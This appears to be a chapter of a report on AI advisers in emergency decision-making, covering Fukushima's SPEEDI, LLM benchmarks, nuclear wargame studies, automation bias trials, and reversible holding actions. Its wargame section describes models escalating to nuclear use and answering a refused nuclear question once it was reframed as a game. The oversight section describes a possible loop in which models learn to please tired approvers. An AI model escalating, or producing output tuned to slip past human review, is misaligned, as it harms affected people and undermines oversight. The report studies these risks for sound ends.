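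An AI adviser could make this problem worse because a language model will attempt almost any question in the same fluent style, whereas a virologist will usually decline to predict unemployment. The page of advice should therefore list what the adviser has not considered, such as costs or the views of the people affected. SAGE's modelling group also compared estimates from several university teams, which had built their own models and could disagree. A single language model lacks this safeguard, and asking it the same question several times is no substitute because its answers are not independent.

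### SPEEDI, a forecast nobody used

After the accident at Three Mile Island, Japan began developing a system called SPEEDI to forecast the spread of radiation. It combined the amount of radioactive material leaving a plant with the wind, rain and terrain, and produced maps of the likely doses. SPEEDI normally relied on a second system for information about the release.

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut the power at Fukushima Daiichi, and the centre that ran SPEEDI for the science ministry never received the information about the release. It used a standard method instead. From that afternoon, it assumed that one unit of radioactivity was released per hour and calculated every hour where the wind would carry it.

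This method can show direction and relative exposure, but not the dose. In an invented example, the map gives village A a value of 50 and village B a value of 5. If the plant releases a thousand times as much, both villages receive a thousand times as much, and A still receives ten times as much as B. The map therefore can't show whether A is in serious danger or hardly affected. The comparison also holds only for the hour shown, because the wind may turn before the main release.

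The results went to the science ministry, the nuclear safety agency, the government's expert safety commission and Fukushima prefecture. The safety agency sent some calculations of its own to the prime minister's office early on 12 March. Staff there treated them as background information, and they did not reach the prime minister, Naoto Kan. The prefecture deleted most of the results it received by email. The science ministry passed results to the American military on 14 March, nine days before the Japanese public saw any.

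The government ordered evacuations in widening circles around the plant, reaching 20 kilometres on the evening of 12 March. Some people from the town of Namie fled north-west to the Tsushima district. On 15 March, wind and rain brought heavy contamination there.

Officials had learned to treat SPEEDI as a way to calculate doses, so many considered it useless without information about the release. Nobody was clearly responsible for deciding whether to pass on a map that showed only direction. Someone could have explained in a short note that the amount was unknown, but that a release that afternoon would probably travel north-west.

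The official investigations disagreed about how much the SPEEDI forecasts would have helped. The government's committee believed that even incomplete forecasts could have helped people choose a better time and direction to leave. The parliamentary commission considered them too inaccurate to guide the first evacuations on their own. Both views are reasonable, since nobody knew when the main release would come, and a family avoiding the radiation could have driven into its path when the wind changed. In 2014 Japan's new nuclear regulator decided to base evacuations on plant conditions and radiation measurements instead of SPEEDI.

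When information is missing, an AI adviser should give the part of the answer that the evidence supports, name the missing figure, and say who might be able to supply it. It should not discard a partial answer, as the officials who used SPEEDI did, or fill the gap with a plausible number, as a typical language model may.

### Tests of AI recommendations

*Can Large Language Models Effectively Support Decision-Making in Sudden Emergencies?* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces EDM-Bench, a standard test for language models. Its 1,179 cases ask a model to judge a statement, choose an answer, write a short reply or produce a structured emergency report. The researchers also built a searchable collection of 3,406 emergency regulations. They report that a model makes more reliable decisions when it looks up the relevant rules and its reasoning is limited to what those rules allow.

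A benchmark score doesn't measure much of the work described so far. Each case is a finished question, so nobody has to find a missing report or notice that two callers saw the same fire. Following regulations is only part of giving good advice, because the regulations may not cover a particular emergency. The score also counts all mistakes equally. A model that scored 95 per cent on EDM-Bench would get about 59 cases wrong, and a buyer would need to know whether those mistakes were wrong form numbers or advice to send a crew into poisonous gas.

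*ChEmREF* (2025) tested six models on emergencies involving 1,035 hazardous chemicals. The best models scored 63.9 per cent on multiple-choice questions from safety exams, but only 52.7 per cent on recommendations such as how far to evacuate, with another language model marking the answers. GPT-4o, the strongest model overall, is now old, so current models may well do better. But the chemicals came from the Emergency Response Guidebook, which already lists recommended distances. Once a crew has identified the chemical, ordinary software can look up the distance with no risk of a made-up figure.

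In a more realistic test, described in *Empowering LLM Agents with Geospatial Awareness*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to recommend the number of personnel and the budget for each day of five large California wildfires in 2020. Software grouped satellite detections into fire areas, then added local population, terrain, weather and the nearest fire stations. It also supplied similar days from nine earlier or concurrent fires. The model had to explain its reasoning briefly, and the software rejected answers with the wrong units or implausible values.

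The results depended heavily on the model. GPT-5's estimates of personnel numbers had a smaller average error than those from a simple formula based on fire physics in four of the five fires, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's did in only one. An agency should therefore test any model against the simplest method it already has, since a model's estimate may come with an impressive explanation and still be less accurate.

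Chen and colleagues scored the models against the number of people fire agencies had deployed, which may not be the number the fires needed. Lightning started hundreds of fires across California that August, and crews were scarce. A model that correctly recommended twice as many people would have scored lower as a result. The models' training data may also have included these well-known fires, which would make the test easier than forecasting for a new fire.

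### Language models in simulated international crises

The most widely reported tests put language models in charge of countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) used models that are now long out of date to run eight invented nations for two simulated weeks. Most models escalated the conflicts, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

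In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used smaller, tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened once by deliberate choice and twice because a rule that simulated accidents raised a less extreme choice to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

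The rules of the game probably contributed to the models' refusal to concede. Each turn, territory moved towards the side that had acted more forcefully, so a concession usually meant losing ground. Refusing to concede may therefore have been partly a strategy for winning.

The effect of deadlines matters more for emergency advice. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Since every page of emergency advice begins with a deadline, an agency should give its adviser the same practice case with and without a deadline and check whether the recommendation is more drastic with one.

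Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, so a game between models provides evidence only about models. They suggest that the models escalated because the published literature on nuclear strategy contains much more about threats and resolve than about backing down, and because governments overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. They would rather have models write scenarios, suggest an opponent's likely responses to human players and analyse the notes afterwards. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, questions the design and interpretation of the accident rule. The ratio in its title comes from only three cases, too few to support any general claim.

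Another objection is that leading a country in a game differs from advising an official. In the game, the model has an opponent to beat and its choice takes effect at once, while an official can ask questions, consult others and reject the advice. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. He doesn't claim that governments will let models launch missiles.

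*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a later study, comes closer to that advisory role. It asked eight models to recommend an action to a government in 151 scenarios written by experts, and put every version of each question to them five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers. They recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

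These figures look far lower than Payne's partly because a game offers many chances to use a weapon. His games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 choices across both sides. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. That is half the rate he observed, and the rules, the opponent and the choice of models probably account for much of the rest.

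The answers in the benchmark were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in the countries' policies, and the study has no human answers for comparison. Language can also matter. In research cited in the benchmark study, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused a direct question about nuclear use but answered when the same decision was part of an academic game.

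Fixed lists of options also kept the models from suggesting alternatives. In a small follow-up that allowed "none of the above" as an answer, 14 of 24 answers on arms control rejected the choice between cooperating and refusing, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. An emergency adviser that has to choose between evacuating a town and doing nothing may likewise fail to mention evacuating a single street, so the format should always allow the adviser to propose an unlisted option.

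A nuclear crisis is very different from a flood, so none of these percentages predict how a model would advise a county, but the method is easy to copy. An agency can put the same request to its adviser five times, changing the order and slightly changing the wording each time, and have software report how often each option came first. If the answers split three to two, the official should see that on the page. Agreement isn't strong evidence that the advice is good. Gemini, the most consistent model on the escalation questions, also recommended nuclear use most often.

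## How commanders use and misuse machine advice

Clear, well-tested advice can still lead to a bad decision if the commander follows it without thinking or ignores it without a good reason. Requiring a signature doesn't solve this problem, because a signature records who is responsible for a decision but not whether that person had time to check the advice, knew anything that could contradict it or felt free to refuse. If an official approves 50 recommendations in a row, a reviewer can't tell from the log whether all 50 were good or the official had stopped reading them.

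A person controls a decision only if they would probably notice bad advice and could then do something else. European law's duty of human oversight covers part of this by requiring that overseers be able to disregard a system's output, but that ability is of little use to someone who can't tell when the advice is bad.

### Errors in both directions

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines for clinical work. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. A commander would make this error by sending ambulances down a flooded road that the adviser lists as open, although a crew has already radioed about the water. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the tool did not prompt them. This could happen if the adviser's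 list of places at risk leaves out a campsite and nobody looks at the map.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure a person sees. A commander who would have guessed that 100 people needed rescue might settle on 60 after reading an estimate of 40. Approval fatigue sets in when people have approved so many requests that they stop paying attention to new ones. Loss of skill takes longer to develop. A planner who always receives a finished summary gets less practice at reading raw reports and may struggle when the tool fails.

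People also reject good advice, perhaps because the tool has raised too many false alarms or because they are already sure of their own explanation. Training that only tells staff to distrust the adviser could therefore make them less likely to follow bad advice but more likely to reject good advice.

### A correct alert that barely helped

The best evidence from a working emergency service concerns advice that people did not use. When someone's heart stops, a dispatcher who recognises this can tell the caller how to start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software in Copenhagen that analysed the audio of emergency calls and recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second.

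The software recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but it also raised far more false alarms. It processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned confirmed arrests. It recognised 85.0 per cent of these, compared with 77.5 per cent for the dispatchers. Only 17.8 per cent of its alerts were correct, compared with 55.8 per cent of the dispatchers' suspicions.

In the randomised trial, chance determined whether the dispatcher saw the software's alert on each of 5,242 calls. The researchers analysed the 654 calls that turned out to be cardiac arrests and met their other conditions. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of the arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5 per cent when they did not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the software raised its alert about 20 seconds sooner.

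Both percentages are higher than the dispatchers' overall 77.5 per cent because the trial included only arrests that the software had flagged, and these were probably easier to recognise. Even so, dispatchers missed 22 arrests with a correct alert on the screen.

The dispatchers had some reason to discount the alerts, since more than four in five were false. The tool gave no explanation for its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, and Blomberg and colleagues accept that they should have trained the dispatchers more. If dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests, but this would have added 1,519 urgent ambulance responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances the city can spare. The service's managers should decide this in advance, because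 a dispatcher can't work it out during a call.

The trial does not rule out a benefit from the alerts. The researchers designed it to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, and a rough calculation from their figures suggests that the true effect could be anything from a slight loss to a gain of about seven points. The same dispatchers also handled both groups of calls, so they may have applied what they learned from the alerts to calls without them. The trial ran in 2018 and 2019, and newer software might raise fewer false alarms. Its main lesson is still that an agency cannot know whether software improves its staff's decisions if it measures only the software's accuracy.

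### When two judges are worse than one

Researchers in other fields have found a similar gap. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the researchers expressed each result in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

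People working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. In creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone, though this gain could be due to chance.

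How well people and AI did together also depended on which was better at the task. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time and people 55 per cent, but together they reached only 69 per cent. In the same researchers' experiment on classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time and people 81 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software.

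Checking an adviser's recommendations can reduce accuracy. In an invented example, an adviser makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are good. An official who approves all of them makes ten mistakes. A second official catches half of the bad recommendations but also rejects one in ten of the good ones, and so makes 14 mistakes, accepting five bad recommendations and refusing nine good ones. The extra mistakes are still worth making if following a bad recommendation could kill someone and refusing a good one only causes a ten-minute delay. An agency therefore needs to count both kinds of mistake and decide how much each one matters.

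Most of the software in the 2024 analysis was older than today's language models, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest. The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), repeated the exercise in *AutoAnalysis* for generative AI, which produces text or images. They drew 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may contain errors.

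The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a job. This is only an association, but it supports having the adviser search 500 messages while a person judges what they mean, rather than both answering the same question. Neither analysis shows that an AI should make an emergency decision alone. The experiments mostly scored performance on set tasks, but a commander also has to decide how much risk to accept on other people's behalf.

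### Wrong advice and short deadlines

Averages like these can hide what happens when the advice is wrong. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which encouraged trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so these figures do not show how often a real product would mislead anyone.

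People also defer to an AI more as its answers become harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the screen design and whether people have to account for their decisions. The radiologists' figures therefore can't predict how a flood commander would behave.

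Research on deadlines is more directly relevant to emergencies. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked members of the public to choose medicines for imaginary aliens using a set of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. In an experiment with 316 people, those who saw the recommendation before answering followed wrong or second-best advice 41 per cent of the time without a timer and 59 per cent with one.

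An earlier experiment with 159 people found no significant increase. Each participant worked both with and without a timer, and people who had hurried once kept hurrying after the timer disappeared, which may have hidden the effect. This also suggests that a commander who has just worked under intense time pressure may keep making rushed decisions after it eases.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They had to answer within ten seconds for half of the images. The AI made their estimates more accurate on average. With the time limit, their typical error fell from 15.3 to 12.2 percentage points.

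But the AI also misled some of them. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the level needed for a particular genetic test. In 38 of 560 assessments, or 7 per cent, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate. In 29, an expert corrected a mistake after seeing a correct estimate. The time limit did not make harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, at 27.8 percentage points on average compared with 19.4 without it. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of these changes may have occurred because people are inconsistent when they judge the same image twice.

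The experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. This is reasonable if the AI is about as accurate as they are and makes different mistakes. Worryingly, the AI's poor estimates still influenced them.

Other research on time pressure is mixed. *From 911 to Hospital (2026)*, which examines AI in emergency medical services, reports that people rely on AI more when they have had little time to study the problem before seeing its advice, and follow it less blindly when they have enough time afterwards. Swaroop and colleagues, however, describe an earlier study in which less time before the advice had no consistent effect, and less time after it usually reduced reliance. Hurried commanders do not always follow the machine's advice, and some people under pressure ignore a new source of information altogether.

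### Recent trials with language models

Doctors have taken part in most of the recent trials, several of which *AI Consilium (2026)* summarises. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. In 2025 the same group found that doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patients' care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with the AI's opinion than with conventional resources, whether they received it before or after forming their own, but they did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

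How much a model's advice helps also depends on the user's experience. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, researchers gave doctors a model's list of possible diagnoses for rare blood diseases. The list improved the performance of less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased lists greatly reduced the improvement, and adding the model's reasoning did not restore it. An inexperienced duty officer may likewise gain the most from an adviser and be the least able to notice its mistakes.

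These trials are the closest evidence available on current language models, but their conditions still differ considerably from those of an emergency. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies have used written cases instead of live consultations. Doctors reading written cases don't have to answer a radio at the same time, as a commander may have to.

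### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airlines and the Iranian air force used. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft and correctly recorded that it was climbing. But crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, and identified it as an F-14 fighter. The captain had less than four minutes to decide. He fired two missiles and destroyed the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

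The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress had probably led the crew to distort the data to fit the attack they expected. The equipment made this easier because the large displays did not show altitude. Operators had to read it from a small screen and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Later analysts proposed another explanation. The system had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a distant American aircraft that was descending, so anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the American aircraft instead of the airliner.

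In the Iraq war of 2003, American Patriot air-defence crews trusted their system when it was wrong. On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, and the battery's software classified it as a radar-homing missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. They believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

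A British board of inquiry found that the classification rules for such missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting also had risks, because Iraq was firing real ballistic missiles. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriots had successfully engaged all nine they fired on. The task force also concluded that the system was too automatic and that operators needed more control over it.

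A rule to trust the machine might have saved the passengers of Flight 655, but the Patriot crew was already following such a rule when it shot down the Tornado. A rule to trust one's own judgement might have saved the Tornado's crew but not the passengers. Both crews would have benefited more from a quick way to check the most important fact. The Vincennes crew needed a display that showed whether the aircraft was climbing, and the Patriot crew needed a link to other units that could see the Tornado. Either check would have to take seconds, because both crews had good reason to think that a delay could kill them.

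### Remedies and their cost in time

The table gives the likely cost of six remedies. Swaroop and colleagues measured the 14 seconds, and the other times are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Extra time | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Record one's own judgement first | 14 seconds in the puzzle experiment; up to a minute for a written line | Hard choices that can wait a few minutes |
| Show the evidence before the recommendation | A few seconds if it is on the same screen | Advice that depends on one or two facts |
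| Name a challenger | One or two minutes, and one person's attention | Decisions that could cost lives |
| Limit approvals per hour | None for each decision, but drafts may queue | Routine messages and orders |
| Rotate the people who approve | Five minutes for each handover | Responses that last many hours |
| Practise without the tool | A few hours a month, outside emergencies | Skills that the fallback needs |

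**Recording one's own judgement first.** In the timed puzzles, people who answered before seeing the advice followed bad recommendations 44 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for those who saw the advice first. They took 55 seconds instead of 41, and their overall accuracy was almost the same. Answering first seemed most useful for people who often followed bad advice. In an exploratory analysis, they got 70 per cent of hard questions right when they answered first and 55 per cent when they did not. Everett's doctors benefited from the AI in either order, so an agency need not require this step for every decision.

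A commander can state an expected answer aloud while the scribe writes it down. This wouldn't suit a cardiac arrest alert, which should appear as soon as possible. It also wouldn't have helped on the Vincennes, where the crew was already too sure of its own explanation.

A model's explanation is a weak safeguard against bad advice, and a fluent one can increase trust in a wrong answer. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations. Their 2026 analysis found that people gained more when the AI gave explanations, but other features of those experiments may account for the difference.

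Evidence, unlike an explanation, is something the commander can check, such as a river gauge reading or the caller's own words about how the patient is breathing. None of these studies directly tested showing evidence before the recommendation. The argument for this order is based on the finding that people defer more when checking is hard, and it takes little effort to try.

**Naming a challenger.** Someone on the Vincennes told the captain that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner. He acknowledged the warning, but the ship still shot it down. A person appointed to challenge the commander therefore needs the right to an answer as well as the right to speak. For example, the commander could be required to say what the crew would expect to see if the aircraft were an airliner, so that someone could look for it. Historical cases support this remedy, but no trial described here tested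 it.

Another AI could act as the critic. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) identified 17 roles that people give to language models in decisions, and found that the choice of role can change a model's answers. A good adviser may therefore be a poor critic, which is a reason to test the AI separately in that role. A person who has seen the original reports is also less likely to share the adviser's mistakes.

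The hourly limit on approvals should leave time for careful checks and short pauses, and drafts beyond the limit would go to a second approver or to the fallback. A supervisor can monitor how long the checks take. If they drop from four minutes to one, for example, and the approver still accepts everything, they have probably stopped reading the drafts.

An agency can test an approver's attention by planting errors in the machine's advice and counting how many the approver catches. It should do this in exercises, because somebody might act on a planted error during a real emergency. Staff may object, with some justification, if managers use the results to judge their performance.

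**Rotation and practice.** Some evidence suggests that skills fade. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one growth that can become cancerous fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers didn't assign the AI at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

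Practice also prepares people for stress. *From 911 to Hospital* describes a simulation in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist actions, while their communication, memory of the case and overall performance got worse. Staff should therefore rehearse the fallback until it is routine, not just read about it once a year.

### Whether oversight wears people down

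Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", which is a deeper problem than a shortage of safeguards. They write about AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task and ask a person for permission along the way. The agent produces more than anyone can read, so the person starts to approve by habit. The person also does less of the underlying work and gradually loses the knowledge needed to spot a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony in 1983, writing that automation takes over the routine work and leaves the hardest cases to people who are out of practice.

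Mitchell and colleagues raise a newer concern, a possible feedback loop that they have not shown to be happening. Developers often train models on people's approval. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, later models may learn to produce more of it, which would make careful checking even harder.

The position paper reports no new experiment. Some of its evidence comes from programmers' own accounts of supervising coding agents, and some from early research, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this shows how using an AI adviser affects emergency staff over several years.

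Critics could reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, or that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine gives people documents to judge, while people using an agent have to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They accept that better tools help and recommend several of the remedies above. But they believe employers must also provide breaks, rotation and practice, and stop rewarding people for approving as much as possible.

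Swaroop and colleagues found some support for the more hopeful view. They sorted participants by how often each followed bad advice in the first half of the experiment. In the second half, those who had followed it less often generally did better with the AI than either unaided people or the AI alone. Some people can therefore oversee an AI well, at least for 20 minutes and on puzzles where all the information is on the screen.

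The argument also applies less strongly to an adviser than to an agent. An adviser that drafts ten messages an hour and can't act gives people far fewer requests to approve, so an agency can largely prevent approval fatigue by limiting the volume. Loss of skill is harder to rule out, especially in an office that uses the adviser every day for summaries and plans. An agency can check for it by timing staff every six months as they work through a similar set of raw reports without the adviser. If they become slower or miss more, the agency should give them back some of the adviser's daily work, even if the summaries they produce with its help still look good.

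## Choosing actions that can be undone

Even an alert commander will sometimes follow bad advice, or have to act before anyone can tell whether the advice is good. A wrong action usually does less harm if people can undo it. A water company that suspects an intruder in its computers can disconnect them for a few hours and reconnect them if the alarm proves false. If it wipes the computers as a precaution without keeping a copy of the data, it can't get the data back.

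A reversible action is one whose effects people can undo within a stated time and with acceptable effort and expense. A holding action is a reversible action that limits harm while people find out more. An AI adviser can suggest holding actions that a busy commander has not considered, such as closing one lane instead of the whole road. It can also mislead the commander by calling an action reversible when some of its effects are permanent.

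### Four questions about an action

Commanders can classify an action by asking whether anyone can undo its effects, who could do so, how fast, and what expense or harm that would involve. The action itself is often easy to reverse even when its effects are not. Police can lift a barrier in a minute, but this doesn't help a patient whose ambulance has already taken a longer route.

A restorable action leaves no lasting loss that matters. A repairable action leaves a loss that somebody can repair, compensate for or agree to accept. An irreversible action has at least one serious effect that nobody can repair or compensate for. The table applies these classes to five common actions. The times in it are rough illustrations, and an agency should replace them with times from its own exercises.

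| Action | Who can undo it | How fast | What may stay lost | Usual class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a server | A technician with access to it | Minutes | Work the server missed, which staff can often enter later | Restorable |
| Close a road | Police or the highway authority | Minutes, plus time for traffic to clear | Time, including ambulances' time | Restorable if ambulances have another good route |
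| Shed electrical load (cut off some customers to protect the network) | The network operator | Minutes to hours, in stages | Spoiled food and lost production | Repairable, unless someone depends on electrical medical equipment |
| Shut a plant | Its operators, after safety checks | Hours to weeks | Lost output, and sometimes damaged equipment | Repairable |
| Evacuate a hospital | The hospital, the ambulance service and every hospital that took patients | Days or weeks | The lives of patients who die because of the move | Irreversible for the frailest patients |

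Whether an action can be undone can depend on how long it lasts. Most households can cope with an hour without electricity in summer, but a winter night without heating could kill someone. A label such as "reversible" therefore needs a time limit.

Software engineers have tried to define undoing more strictly. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring exactly what an AI agent has changed. First, somebody must have saved the earlier state in full. Second, whoever undoes the change must already have the authority to do so, without needing anyone else to step in. Third, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. Few emergency actions meet the third condition. For example, drivers turn round when they reach a closed road, and nobody can unsend a public warning.

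Undoing an action can do harm even when it restores the earlier state exactly. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased edits that somebody else had made in the meantime. Removing a new database table left the database looking just as it had at the start, but also deleted a row added later. A road crew could make a similar mistake by reopening a street without checking whether firefighters had since laid hoses across it.

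It can also be hard to agree on an action's class. Sufi rated 148 software tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. The pair's draft list already gave each tool a class, and only 75 of the ratings matched it. Of the other 73, 67 put the tool in a class that is harder to undo. Nobody knows which ratings were right, so this is not an error rate. The disagreement suggests that a commander should not rely on a quick label from one person or one AI. The best person to check the label is the one who would have to undo the action.

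### What it is worth to keep a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why an irreversible choice needs a stronger case than a reversible one. Suppose officials are deciding whether to cut down an old forest. If they wait, they can still cut it down next year, but if they cut it down now and later learn that it was worth more standing, they can't act on that information. Officials who compare only the average benefits of cutting down and keeping the forest will therefore cut too often, because they leave out the benefit of being able to act on what they learn later. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value. It is zero if nothing the officials could learn would change their decision.

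The water company's alarm is a useful example, here with invented numbers. The company puts the chance of a real intruder at 30 per cent. An intruder would do damage costing 100 if not stopped, in units of perhaps £10,000. Shutting down the whole system prevents the damage but costs 40. Doing nothing costs 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average, less than the 40 for a shutdown, so a company with only these two choices would do nothing and accept a 30 per cent chance of the damage.

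The company can also take a holding action, in which its crews disconnect the pumps from the computer network and work them by hand for four hours, at a cost of 5, while a specialist checks the computers' logs. If manual operation prevents all damage during those hours and the specialist always determines correctly whether there is an intruder, the company shuts down only when there is one, and its average cost is 5 + 0.3 × 40 = 17.

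If the crews worked the pumps by hand and the specialist learned nothing, the company would face the same choice with 5 already spent, and its average cost would be 35. If the specialist learns the truth, the average cost falls to 17. The difference of 18 is the quasi-option value and also the most the company should pay for this holding action.

Real checks are less reliable. Suppose the specialist's test is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not there is an intruder. Out of 100 alarms, 30 are real and 70 are false. The test detects 24 of the 30 intruders and wrongly reports another 14, so the company shuts down 38 times, at a total cost of 1,520. The six missed intruders do damage costing 600. The 100 holds cost 500, which brings the total to 2,620, or 26.2 per alarm.

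| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Full shutdown | 40 |
| Do nothing | 30 |
| Hold, then act on a test that is right 80% of the time | 26.2 |
| Hold with a perfect test, but 20% of the damage happens during the hold | 23 |
| Hold, then act on a perfect test | 17 |

The hold is still the cheapest choice with the weaker test, but only by a small margin. If the test were right less than about 72 per cent of the time, the company would do better to do nothing and save the 5.

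A hold may also not stop all the damage, because an intruder might already have left a program running inside the pump controls, for example. Even with a perfect test, holding is worse than doing nothing if more than 43 per cent of the damage happens during the hold. With the test that is right 80 per cent of the time, this limit falls to about 16 per cent. A commander should therefore ask how much harm will get through in the next four hours and how much loss the hold itself will cause.

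The calculation can also show how precise an estimate needs to be. With a perfect test and no damage during the hold, holding has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of a real intruder is between about 8 and 87 per cent. Two officials who put that chance at 20 and 60 per cent can order the hold without settling their disagreement. With the weaker test, the range narrows to about 23 to 61 per cent, so their estimates lead to different choices. An AI adviser can fill in a table like this quickly, but ordinary software should do the arithmetic.

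An average is a poor guide when the loss is a person's life, because later savings can't compensate the person who died. The method is more useful for showing which assumption the decision depends on, such as the reliability of the test, so people can spend their limited time checking it.

### An order that expires

Someone has to be responsible for ending a holding action. Otherwise, a road closure may outlast the flood, or a hospital may work on paper for a week because each department thinks another is checking the server. A short order form can prevent this. The example below continues the water company's emergency, and all its details are invented.

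| Part of the order | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep a possible intruder away from the pump controls while a specialist checks the logs |
| Approver | The incident commander, by name, at 2:00 p.m. |
| Expiry time | 6:00 p.m. The crews can work the pumps safely until 8:00. |
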